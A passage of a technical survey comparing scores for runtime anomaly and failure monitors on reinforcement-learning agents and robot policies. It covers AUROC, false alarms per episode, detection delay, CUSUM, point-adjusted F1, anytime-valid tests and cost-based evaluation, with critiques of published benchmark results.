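Two of the individual results resemble monitors C and D. Kernel density on the stuck actuator and PEDM on enlarged movements had similar AUROCs, 0.919 and 0.927. Kernel density had the higher AUPRC, 0.941 compared with 0.883, but at 95% detection its false-alarm rate was 50.9%, compared with 17.0% for PEDM. A likely reason is that a stuck actuator soon puts the craft in very strange positions on most steps but leaves it looking ordinary on others, whereas enlarged movements have a smaller effect on nearly every step.

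On the main-engine fault, time-series features had a lower false-alarm rate than PEDM at 95% detection (76.4% compared with 87.6%), but their AUROC was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Selecting on the false-alarm rate alone would have meant choosing a detector with no general ability to recognise the fault.

Mittag and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main score for the benchmark and AUPRC as a secondary check on precision. AUROC is a sensible choice for a benchmark that isn't tied to a particular machine. The AUPRC figures are less useful because they measure precision at a base rate of 50%.

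The November results are averages over six environments and four faults. ACTI, the study's new detector, has both a forward and a backward model. The table includes two variants, one that leaves out the agent's actions and one that adds a score for unusual combinations of state and action.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.959 | 12.8% |
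| ACTI with state-action score | 0.957 | 0.957 | 13.0% |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.950 | 15.0% |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.919 | 22.0% |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 0.913 | 24.0% |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.890 | 20.6% |
| DEXTER with cumulative sum | 0.900 | 0.904 | 28.5% |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.893 | 22.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.866 | 34.5% |
| State-action score alone | 0.862 | 0.870 | 35.0% |
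| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.858 | 32.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.832 | 38.5% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.740 | 0.751 | 50.5% |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.732 | 60.8% |
| Lyapunov exponents | 0.630 | 0.645 | 82.9% |

The top three and bottom three are the same on every score, but the order in the middle changes. DEXTER has a lower AUROC than PEDM but also a lower false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Adding a cumulative sum to DEXTER raises its AUPRC but lowers its AUROC. Kernel density came third in July and second to last in November, so changing the faults, environments and policies affected its rank more than changing the score did.

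The choice of score also affected one of the study's main conclusions. Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with a version that has only the forward model, to find out whether the backward model helped. The full version's AUROC was 0.002 lower, which was not significant ($p = 0.42$). Its AUPRC was 0.004 lower, which was significant ($p = 0.008$). They corrected for the three comparisons on each score, but not for testing four scores. Multiplying the AUPRC p-value by four to correct for this gives $p = 0.03$, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

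The difference suggests that the forward-only version ranks samples slightly better near the top of the score range, which AUPRC weights more heavily. A gap of 0.004 is too small to matter much in practice, but it is statistically significant because the study compared the two versions on the same 60 policies and the differences were consistent. As Mittag and colleagues point out, the lack of a significant difference in AUROC doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good by that measure.

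### Choosing a score

The table matches common questions to scores. The last column gives monitor A's value at base rates of 50% and 1%, or a single value if the score doesn't depend on the base rate.

| Question | Score | As OOD samples become rarer | Monitor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do OOD samples generally score higher than ID samples? | AUROC | No change | Needs all thresholds |
| How reliable are the highest-scoring alarms at a given base rate? | AUPRC | Falls, as does its chance level | Needs all thresholds |
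| How good are the F1 trade-offs across thresholds, compared with a constant alarm? | Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | Changes, and poor monitors can still score highly | Needs all thresholds |
| How many false alarms does it take to catch nearly every OOD sample? | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | No change | Needs a threshold with 95% detection |
| How many OOD samples can the monitor catch within a false-alarm budget? | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | No change, but the affordable budget shrinks | 0.90 at a 5% budget |
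| How well do alarms separate the classes if each class counts equally? | Youden's J or balanced accuracy | No change | 0.85 or 0.925 |
| How closely do the alarms match the labels, counting all four outcomes? | Matthews coefficient | Usually falls | 0.85 and 0.36 |
| How good is the balance between precision and detection rate? | F1 | Falls | 0.92 and 0.26 |
| What share of alarms will be correct? | Precision at the expected base rate | Falls | 0.95 and 0.15 |

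## Scoring alarms over time

An alarm often ends the episode. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for robots, a single failure flag either aborts the task or hands control to a human. A per-step score still counts what the monitor would have done after that point, even though it no longer matters. An operator who stops the machine at the first alarm needs to know how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and how long it takes to raise one after a fault begins.

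### False alarms per episode

A small false-alarm rate per step adds up over an episode. If false alarms were independent across steps, a monitor with a per-step rate of 0.1% would interrupt 39% of clean 500-step episodes. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a per-step rate of about 0.002%.

Real scores are correlated from step to step, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If the average run lasts ten steps, the same 0.1% of steps forms a tenth as many separate alarms, and only about 5% of episodes contain one. The share of episodes with a false alarm can range from 0.1%, if false alarms fill whole episodes, to 50%, if no episode has more than one false-alarm step. The per-step rate is therefore a poor guide to how often false alarms interrupt the agent, and the tester has to count the interruptions directly on complete clean episodes.

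Two measures are useful. **False alarms per episode** is the average number of separate false alarms in a clean episode, with a continuous run counted once. If the first alarm stops the agent, each episode has at most one, so the average is the share of clean episodes interrupted. **Mean time between false alarms** is the number of clean steps divided by the number of separate false alarms. It suits a machine that runs continuously, without natural episodes. If false alarms occur independently on 0.1% of clean steps, the mean time is about 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second.

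The average run length, which is the expected time to the first false alarm, is easy to confuse with the share of clean episodes interrupted when setting a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues tested two detectors from statistics, both of which require the user to choose an average run length, and set it to the average length of an episode. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, that setting interrupts about 63% of clean episodes. Limiting the share to 1% would require an average run length of about 100 episodes.

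A monitor can also exceed the false-alarm limit set for it. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies that act on camera images and language instructions, set one monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the monitor's actual rate averaged 26.5%.

### Detection delay and missed faults

**Detection delay** is the number of steps from the onset $t^*$ to the first alarm at or after it:

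$$d = \min\{t \ge t^* : z_t > c\} - t^*,$$

where $z_t$ is the monitor's score and $c$ the threshold. If the monitor never raises an alarm, $d$ is undefined, and the tester has to decide what to enter in the average.

Suppose a fast monitor catches 12 of 20 faults, each after 10 steps, while a slow monitor catches all 20, each after 100 steps. Each fault begins at step 166 of a 500-step episode, so 334 steps remain.

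| Summary | Fast monitor | Slow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, misses left out | 10 | 100 |
| Average delay, misses entered as 334 | 140 | 100 |
| Average delay, 1,000-step episodes, misses entered as 834 | 340 | 100 |
| Median delay | 10 | 100 |
| Share of faults caught within 50 steps | 60% | 0% |
| Share of faults caught within 150 steps | 60% | 100% |

Leaving out misses makes a monitor that catches only the easy faults look better than it is. Counting each miss as the time remaining in the episode penalises misses, but the penalty depends on where the tester cut off the episode. The measures in the last two rows avoid both problems and are also the easiest to use, because an operator usually knows roughly how long the machine can run with a fault before it does damage.

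When a monitor misses an anomaly, Mittag and colleagues record a detection delay of 334 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length, although their anomalies start at random times. A miss therefore counts as a delay of about 200 steps even if the anomaly began 20 steps before the end of the episode.

Delay is also meaningless without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a delay of zero, and one that raises alarms at random on 2% of steps has an average delay of 49 steps, whatever the fault. If the first alarm stops the agent, an alarm before the fault begins should count as a false stop, because the run would have ended before the fault.

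### The cumulative-sum test

A monitor that judges each step separately can miss a small fault indefinitely, even if the fault raises the score on nearly every step. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess over time. With $e_t$ as the score, $v$ as its average under clean conditions and $k$ as a small allowance called the slack, the running total is

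$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold $h$. Scores below $v+k$ reduce $g_t$, but never below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't delay a later alarm.

In this invented example, $v = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$, and a fault begins at step 5.

| Step | Score | Score minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
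| 2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 (onset) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 (alarm) |

The highest score, 2.6, came before the fault, so no threshold on single scores could catch the fault without also raising a false alarm at step 2. CUSUM catches the fault with a delay of three steps.

If the fault raises the average score to $m$, the total grows by about $m - v - k$ per step, and the delay is roughly $h/(m-v-k)$. A higher threshold $h$ reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay in proportion. More slack $k$ also reduces false alarms, but the test is then poor at detecting a fault that raises the average by less than $k$.

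### DEXTER+C

DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to the scores of DEXTER, the time-series detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, with a window of ten steps. The user chooses only the share of clean episodes that the monitor may stop by mistake, which Nasvytis and colleagues set to 1%. The procedure has three steps:

1. On half of the held-out clean data, compute the average score $\bar{A}$.
2. On the other half, add up $A_t - \bar{A}$ through each episode and record the highest total. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these maxima.
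3. In deployment, update $S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A})$ and stop the agent when $S_t$ exceeds the threshold.

Limiting the share of clean episodes stopped to 1% is a better target than a per-step rate, because an operator would notice the stopped episodes. But in the published pseudocode, the total resets at zero in step 3 and not in step 2. The total with resets is never lower than the one without, so the monitor can stop more than 1% of clean episodes. If clean scores were independent, the true share would be about 2%. Score drift could raise it much further. For example, the clean score might average 0.1 below $\bar{A}$ for the first 100 steps of an episode and 0.1 above it for the next 100. Without resets, the total falls to −10 and climbs back to zero, so the recorded maximum is close to zero. With resets, it stays near zero and then climbs to 10, so the monitor would stop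 almost every clean episode.

DEXTER+C also has no slack, so its running total tends to rise even when nothing is wrong. If the scores are independent, a threshold that stops 2% of clean 200-step episodes would stop about 80% of clean 2,000-step episodes. A threshold is therefore valid only for episodes about as long as those used to set it.

Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER+C with PEDM+C, which applies the same test to PEDM's prediction errors. In their new scenarios, the policy had trained with random noise, and the anomaly changed how the noise at one step depended on earlier steps without changing its size. They also used older tests in which the actions or the physics change. The table averages their published detection times, in steps, over the conditions in each row.

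| Anomaly | Environment | DEXTER+C | PEDM+C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | CartPole | 17 | 146 |
| Correlated noise in observations | Acrobot | 20 | 165 |
| Correlated noise in observations | Reacher (robot arm) | 79 | 109 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | CartPole | 26 | 58 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | Reacher | 136 | 197 |
| Minor change to actions or physics | CartPole | 45 | 142 |
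| Minor change to actions or physics | Reacher | 50 | 200 |
| Severe change to actions or physics | CartPole | 85 | 1.7 |
| Severe change to actions or physics | Reacher | 71 | 169 |

DEXTER+C is faster than PEDM+C in every row except severe changes on CartPole, where PEDM+C reacts almost immediately and DEXTER+C reacts only after its window fills with unusual readings. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

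Some of the results are odd, though. On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe external force, but PEDM+C took 200.8 steps on average, so it almost never raised an alarm. One possible reason is that Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is higher, AUROC or one minus AUROC. A detector whose scores fall during an anomaly then gets a high AUROC, but CUSUM responds only to a rise. DEXTER+C's times for the ten minor changes are also very similar, from 42 to 54 steps. Alarms that had little to do with the anomaly could produce the same pattern. The number of clean episodes that each monitor stopped would show whether false alarms explain it, but the paper gives only the 1% target.

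### Delays in *OOD-RL-Bench*

In the LunarLander benchmark from Mittag and colleagues, PEDM ranked samples best but had the longest average delay of the eight detectors, at 271.9 steps out of a possible 334. The time-series detector had the shortest, at 49.2 steps, followed by Mahalanobis distance at 108.9. The benchmark's own CUSUM detector averaged 145.5.

PEDM was slow because of its maximum-score threshold. Many of its scores after the onset were higher than the clean scores at the same time step but still below that maximum.

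For four of the nine faults, the best-ranked detector raised an alarm within one step on average. The table lists the other five faults, with each detector's AUROC in brackets.

| Fault | Delay of best-ranked detector | Delay of fastest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged movements | PEDM, 297.3 (0.927) | Time-series features, 26.9 (0.899) |
| Gradually enlarged movements | PEDM, 326.1 (0.869) | Time-series features, 81.3 (0.799) |
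| Stuck actuator | Kernel density, 45.3 (0.919) | Mahalanobis distance, 32.1 (0.889) |
| Delayed observations | PEDM, 322.8 (0.697) | Time-series features, 72.6 (0.533) |
| Altered response to the main engine | PEDM, 334.0 (0.636) | CUSUM, 145.9 (0.470) |

On enlarged movements, the time-series detector looks like the better choice, since its AUROC is only slightly lower and it raises an alarm 270 steps sooner. The short delays in the last two rows are less convincing. An AUROC of 0.533 is barely better than guessing, and an alarm that went off at random on 1.3% of steps would match the delay of 72.6, while one that went off on 0.6% of steps would match CUSUM's delay of 145.9. These "fastest" detectors may have been raising false alarms that happened to fall after the onset.

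Mittag and colleagues don't tabulate false-alarm rates at the thresholds that produced these delays, so the results compare the rules for setting thresholds as much as the detectors. PEDM with a lower threshold might well beat the time-series detector. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold so that it interrupts the same share of clean episodes, say 5%, and then compare the delays.

### F1 over segments

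Counting segments instead of steps also reduces the weight of long alarms. The *OOD-RL-Bench* software merges each continuous run of alarms into one detection and compares it with the faulty interval.

The episode from the section on labelling has a false alarm on steps 120 to 124, a fault from step 166 and an alarm from step 226 to the end. F1 is 0.89 when counted by step. Counting by segment gives the false alarm as much weight as an operator would. There is then one correct detection, one false one and no miss, so precision is 0.5, the detection rate is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

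Segment scores also have weaknesses. If the false alarm flickers, covering only steps 120, 122 and 124, it becomes three segments and F1 falls to 0.40, even though fewer steps are wrong. To avoid this, testers usually merge alarms that are only a few steps apart. If any overlap with the fault makes a segment correct, a constant alarm forms a single correct segment and gets an F1 of 1. The 60-step delay also has no effect on the score.

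### Point-adjusted F1

Research on anomalies in time series, such as server logs and spacecraft telemetry, long used a more generous rule called point adjustment. If an alarm occurs at any step of an anomaly, every step of that anomaly counts as detected, because one alarm is enough to alert an operator. The tester then computes F1 by step as usual. But false alarms still count one step at a time, so one lucky hit on a long anomaly can outweigh many false alarms.

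*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) traces the point-adjustment rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. According to Lyu, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. In Lyu's own check on synthetic data, random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.891.

Applying the rule to a lander episode with 166 clean steps and 334 faulty ones shows why. An alarm that goes off at random on 2% of steps produces an average of 3.3 false alarms and 6.7 correct ones, and has a 99.9% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The table gives its F1 under point adjustment and several alternatives, calculated from total counts over many episodes.

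| Scoring rule | F1 of the random alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 by step | 0.04 |
| Point-adjusted | 0.99 |
| Credit only for steps from the first hit onwards | 0.92 |
| Full credit, but only for a hit within 20 steps of onset | 0.50 |
| Fault and each false alarm count as one event | 0.38 |
| Full credit only if alarms cover at least 20% of the fault | 0.04 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scores for time-series anomalies, describes most of these alternatives. Giving credit only from the first hit onward accounts for delay, but it does little to stop random alarms from scoring well when the fault is long. A deadline works better and also suits monitors meant to give early warning. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark for industrial monitoring, combines a deadline with counting by event, so that a long anomaly can't hide false alarms. The 20% rule comes from Kim and colleagues,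 who let the tester choose the percentage. The rule completely stops random alarms from scoring well, but it would also fail a monitor that raised one brief, prompt alarm, even though an operator who stops the machine needs only that.

Two newer scores give partial credit for alarms near an anomaly. Affiliation F1 measures how close alarms and anomalies are in time, and the volume under the surface (VUS) averages a ranking score over buffers of different widths around each anomaly. Lyu tested these and other replacements on 250 series, each with one anomaly covering a median of 0.34% of the series. For each series, he checked whether random scores did at least 90% as well as the best of six real detectors. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of series for any replacement. The best of 41 attempts did so on 98% of series for affiliation F1 and about 60% for scores based on the ROC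 curve, but on only 6 to 14% for most scores based on precision and for the rule from Kim and colleagues.

Lyu recommends metrics based on precision, and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried. The first recommendation depends on anomalies being rare. Random anomaly scores do badly on precision in the main test because they can't do much better than the base rate, which was under 1%. In the lander episode the base rate is 66.8%, so random scores would reach a precision of about 66.8%.

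A chance correction helps at any base rate. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider VUS buffer can raise the score by chance alone, and borrows a correction from research on clustering:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{V - V_{\text{rand}}}{V_{\max} - V_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $V_{\text{rand}}$ is the expected score of a random detector and $V_{\max}$ the score of a perfect one. A single random attempt had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68 in Lyu's test. Against that baseline, an affiliation F1 of 0.80 becomes 0.375.

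### Failure monitors for robot policies

Recent studies of robot policies usually predict whether an episode will fail, rather than whether conditions are unfamiliar, but they face the same problem of timing. They tend to report false alarms and detection time together. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* explains why neither is enough alone: a monitor that waits until the last step can be very accurate, and one that flags every episode at the first step has a perfect detection time. The paper combines the two in a score called timestep-wise accuracy,

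$$\mathrm{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{share of successes with no alarm} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{flagged}} (1 - D_i)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of failed episodes and $D_i$ is the time of the alarm as a fraction of the maximum episode length. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm immediately.

The paper's monitor averaged a TWA of 0.65 across five tasks, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. Its results for two kinds of threshold show how the score trades false alarms against more and earlier detections. With thresholds that limit false alarms over the whole episode, the monitor flagged 16% of successful episodes and 72% of failures, at an average of 47% of the maximum episode length. With a separate percentile at each time step, which has no such limit, it flagged 35% of successes and 91% of failures, at an average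 of 30%. The second version had the higher TWA, 0.65 against 0.62, but many operators would prefer the first because it has fewer than half as many false alarms.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports timing more informatively, by fixing the false-alarm rate at 5% and giving the share of failures caught by each quarter of the episode. The paper's own monitor estimates how far a robot has got through its task and raises an alarm if the robot falls behind schedule. SAFE has two versions, one of which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and Robometer is a large model that estimates progress from video.

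| Monitor | Caught by 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SAFE without memory | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with memory | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Robometer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

SAFE without memory catches the most failures by the end, but the version with memory catches more at every earlier point. The last column is misleading on its own because Bhardwaj and colleagues define mean detection time over only the failures a monitor flags. Robometer appears faster than SAFE without memory, but it catches fewer than half as many failures, and its misses don't count against it. If all the columns use the same thresholds, giving each miss a detection time of 1 changes the means to about 0.89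 for Robometer and 0.81 for SAFE without memory, which reverses their order.

These times also run from the start of the episode, so they include time when nothing had gone wrong yet. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines a failure time, the point at which the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to need help. Subtracting it from the alarm time gives a delay, which is negative if the alarm came before the failure.

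Episode length can distort all of these results. Failed episodes often run until the time limit while successful ones end early, so a score that accumulates over time can identify failures just because their episodes are longer. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* found that such a score made an earlier method detect failures late, so its own score adds up only the most recent steps. In *RESCUE*, all 262 failures were timeouts at 220 steps. A score based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979, which fell to 0.637 after correcting for episode length. Varying lengths also cause problems for thresholds that change over time, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a fixed one.

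*RESCUE* also compares each monitor's timing with that of random alarms on the same episodes. For one policy and set of tasks, a SAFE-style monitor timed its alarms no better than chance. The random baseline takes little compute and would make the delays in *OOD-RL-Bench* much easier to interpret.

### Anytime-valid tests

CUSUM run without a time limit will eventually raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid monitor keeps the probability of *ever* raising one to at most $\alpha$, however long it runs (*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, 2026).

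*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a safety certificate. This is a function $B$ of the system's state that is at least 1 outside a safe region and, on average, never increases from one step to the next. If the certificate holds, a system that starts with a low $B$ will probably stay safe. A certificate learned from data may be wrong or stop holding when conditions change, so the monitor tests for evidence that $B$ is rising.

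The evidence works like a gambler's money. The monitor starts with $M_0 = 1$ and at each step bets on a rise:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t \ge 0$, can depend only on what has already happened, and it must be small enough that $M$ can't become negative. If the certificate holds, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so $M$ doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives

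$$\Pr\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 20, and at most 5% of episodes in which the certificate holds will contain an alarm. This limit holds even if the steps are correlated, and setting the threshold requires no calibration data.

The limit applies to each episode separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 episodes at or below 5%, the operator can allow each episode a 0.005% chance, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. If a fault makes $M$ grow by 10% per step, the alarm comes after 104 steps instead of 32.

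Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during an episode of at most $K$ steps, setting it to $a^{K-t}/\alpha$ at step $t$. If $a$ is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$, so brief early disturbances don't trigger alarms, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. If $a$ is below 1, the threshold starts low, so alarms can come sooner, but the limit is weaker. They ran 1,000 episodes from each of 1,000 starting states in one simulated system with a valid certificate. The highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% with a constant threshold, well below the 5% limit, and 3.5% with a low early threshold, for which the limit was 13.6%.

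None of this guarantees that the monitor will detect a fault, or will do so within a given time. The guarantee also concerns the certificate rather than unfamiliar conditions in general, so a fault that leaves $B$ steady gives no evidence, and a badly learned certificate can cause alarms under normal conditions. To use the method with a score like PEDM's, a tester would need a bet known not to gain on average in clean data, and score drift makes that hard to establish.

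In a test with a robot arm, Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand, and locked the arm at the first alarm. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty episodes. This fell to 65 with a high early threshold, 40 with a constant one and 19 with a low one. The low threshold raised no alarms in the fault-free episodes, although its theoretical limit on false alarms was about 27%. In most of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm.

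## Scoring monitors by the consequences of their alarms

Whether a monitor is worth having depends on the harm from a missed fault and the harm from a false alarm. F1 doesn't account for either. A tester who can estimate both harms, even roughly, can calculate the total harm a monitor's mistakes will cause.

### Expected cost

Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per sample is

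$$\pi(1-T)\,C_M + (1-\pi)F\,C_F.$$

The cost $C_M$ is how much worse a miss is than a correct alarm, and $C_F$ is how much worse a false alarm is than silence. Both must use the same unit, but it could be money, hours or injuries, because only the ratio $c = C_M/C_F$ affects which monitor has the lower total cost.

Monitor A catches 90% of OOD samples with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and monitor B catches 60% with a rate of 0.1%. A is cheaper when its extra detections are worth more than its extra false alarms cost:

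$$c > \frac{0.049\,(1-\pi)}{0.30\,\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 1%, A's errors do less total harm once a miss is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 163 times.

The operator could also do without a monitor, which costs $\pi C_M$ per sample, or leave the machine in its fallback mode permanently, which costs $(1-\pi)C_F$. The table gives the range of cost ratios for which each option is cheapest.

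| Base rate | No monitor | Monitor B | Monitor A | Permanent fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.015 | 0.015 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 86 | above 86 |
| 1% | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 16 | 16 to 940 | above 940 |
| 0.1% | below 1.7 | 1.7 to 163 | 163 to 9,490 | above 9,490 |

At a base rate of 1%, B has the higher F1, 0.71 against 0.26, whether a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm or 500 times as harmful.

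When faults are rare, only the product $\pi c$ matters, and A does better than B once $\pi c$ reaches about 0.16. This helps an operator who knows roughly what undetected faults cost per year but not how frequent they are or how severe each one is.

The formula counts the error on each sample separately, which makes little sense when the samples are time steps, since a fault missed for 300 steps may cause only one accident. If the first alarm stops the machine, the episode is a better unit, and an alarm that comes too late to help counts as a miss. If a third of A's detections come too late, its useful detection rate falls to 60%, and B has the lower expected cost at every cost ratio, provided all of B's alarms come in time.

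### The cost ratio that F1 assumes

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also minimises a cost, but with a ratio that nobody chose. Suppose a test set has $n$ OOD samples, and a monitor makes $m$ misses and $a$ false alarms. Its F1 is $2(n-m)/(2n-m+a)$, which is at least $k$ exactly when

$$(2-k)\,m + k\,a \le 2n(1-k).$$

The left side is a total cost, with a weight of $2-k$ on each miss and $k$ on each false alarm. Now let $k$ be the highest F1 that any threshold achieves, $\mathrm{F1}_{\max}$. No threshold can bring the total below the right side, and the best one exactly reaches it. Maximising F1 is therefore the same as minimising cost with

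$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} = \frac{2-\mathrm{F1}_{\max}}{\mathrm{F1}_{\max}}.$$

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) proves this for any set of classifiers and for finite datasets. The result also agrees with the rule from Lipton and colleagues that the best probability threshold for F1 is half the maximum F1. With fixed costs, a monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds $1/(1+c)$, and setting this threshold equal to half the maximum F1 gives the same ratio.

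The implied ratio is about 1.2 when the best F1 is 0.92 and 6.6 when it is 0.26. A better detector on the same machine has a higher best F1, so it is tuned as if misses were less serious, although the accidents are just as bad. With $F_\beta$, the ratio still depends on the detector's best score. It becomes $(1+\beta^2-F_{\max})/F_{\max}$, where $F_{\max}$ is the highest $F_\beta$. For $\beta = 2$, it is 4.6 when $F_{\max}$ is 0.9 and 9 when $F_{\max}$ is 0.5.

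The implied ratio can be far from the real one. The table shows results for the invented monitor with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.98, assuming that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. It covers 100,000 samples, 100 of which are OOD (a base rate of 0.1%).

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | F1 | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35 (highest F1) | 36 | 40 | 0.41 | 6,410 |
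| 2.27 (lowest cost) | 77 | 1,170 | 0.11 | 3,490 |

The threshold with the highest F1 costs nearly twice as much as the cheapest one. The implied ratio here is only 3.9.

F1 doesn't weight misses in proportion to $1/\pi$, even if their cost does grow that way, as Nikolopoulos argues. For this monitor, the implied ratio rises only from 1.1 to 3.9 as the base rate falls 668-fold, from 66.8% to 0.1%.

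### Criticism of F1 in medical prediction

Medical statisticians object to F1 for related reasons. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. They wanted a measure to be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the right ones. They also wanted it either to describe statistical performance alone or to weigh errors by their actual consequences. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and fourteen met only one. Only F1 met neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats this finding.

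Their case study is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. A common recommendation is advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. In the test data, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, all the strictly proper measures improved, but F1 and most other summary scores for classification became markedly worse. The corrected model caught more cancers but led to more unnecessary operations, and F1 penalised that trade-off even though the 10% threshold was chosen to allow it.

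They recommend net benefit instead, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by cost:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{N} - \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{FP}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. Net benefit ranks monitors in the same order as expected cost. Before the correction, ADNEX found 414 cancers and flagged 164 benign tumours, which gives a net benefit of 0.44 at $c = 9$. Advanced surgery for every woman would score 0.43. The corresponding F1 scores are 0.82 and 0.65, which make the model's advantage look much larger. At these costs, the advantage is worth about 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 women.

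Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit alongside AUROC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. All of these suit OOD monitors except the plot of predicted against observed risk, because many monitors output a distance or a prediction error instead of a probability. For these monitors, a tester can state the costs and search separate data for the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

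They also criticise fixed targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the same target can imply very different costs at different prevalences. Choosing a monitor by its false-alarm rate at 95% detection has the same weakness.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Expected cost treats every miss as equally harmful. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure what happens to the machine instead. They give each situation a safety return, which is low if harm follows, and a mission return, which measures progress on the task. Averaging over the test situations gives three measures:

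- **Safety gain** is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety return of a perfect model minus that of the monitored one.
- **Availability cost** is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. In the simplest version, all errors are equally harmful and all needless rejections are equally undesirable. Safety gain is then the share of all samples that are caught errors, residual hazard is the share that are missed errors, and the third measure is the share that are needless rejections.

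*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used this version for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked image properties such as brightness, and a third checked the model's internal activity. The table gives the paper's results on 2,212 images. F1 and the last row are calculated from the published figures.

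| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.23 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.21 |
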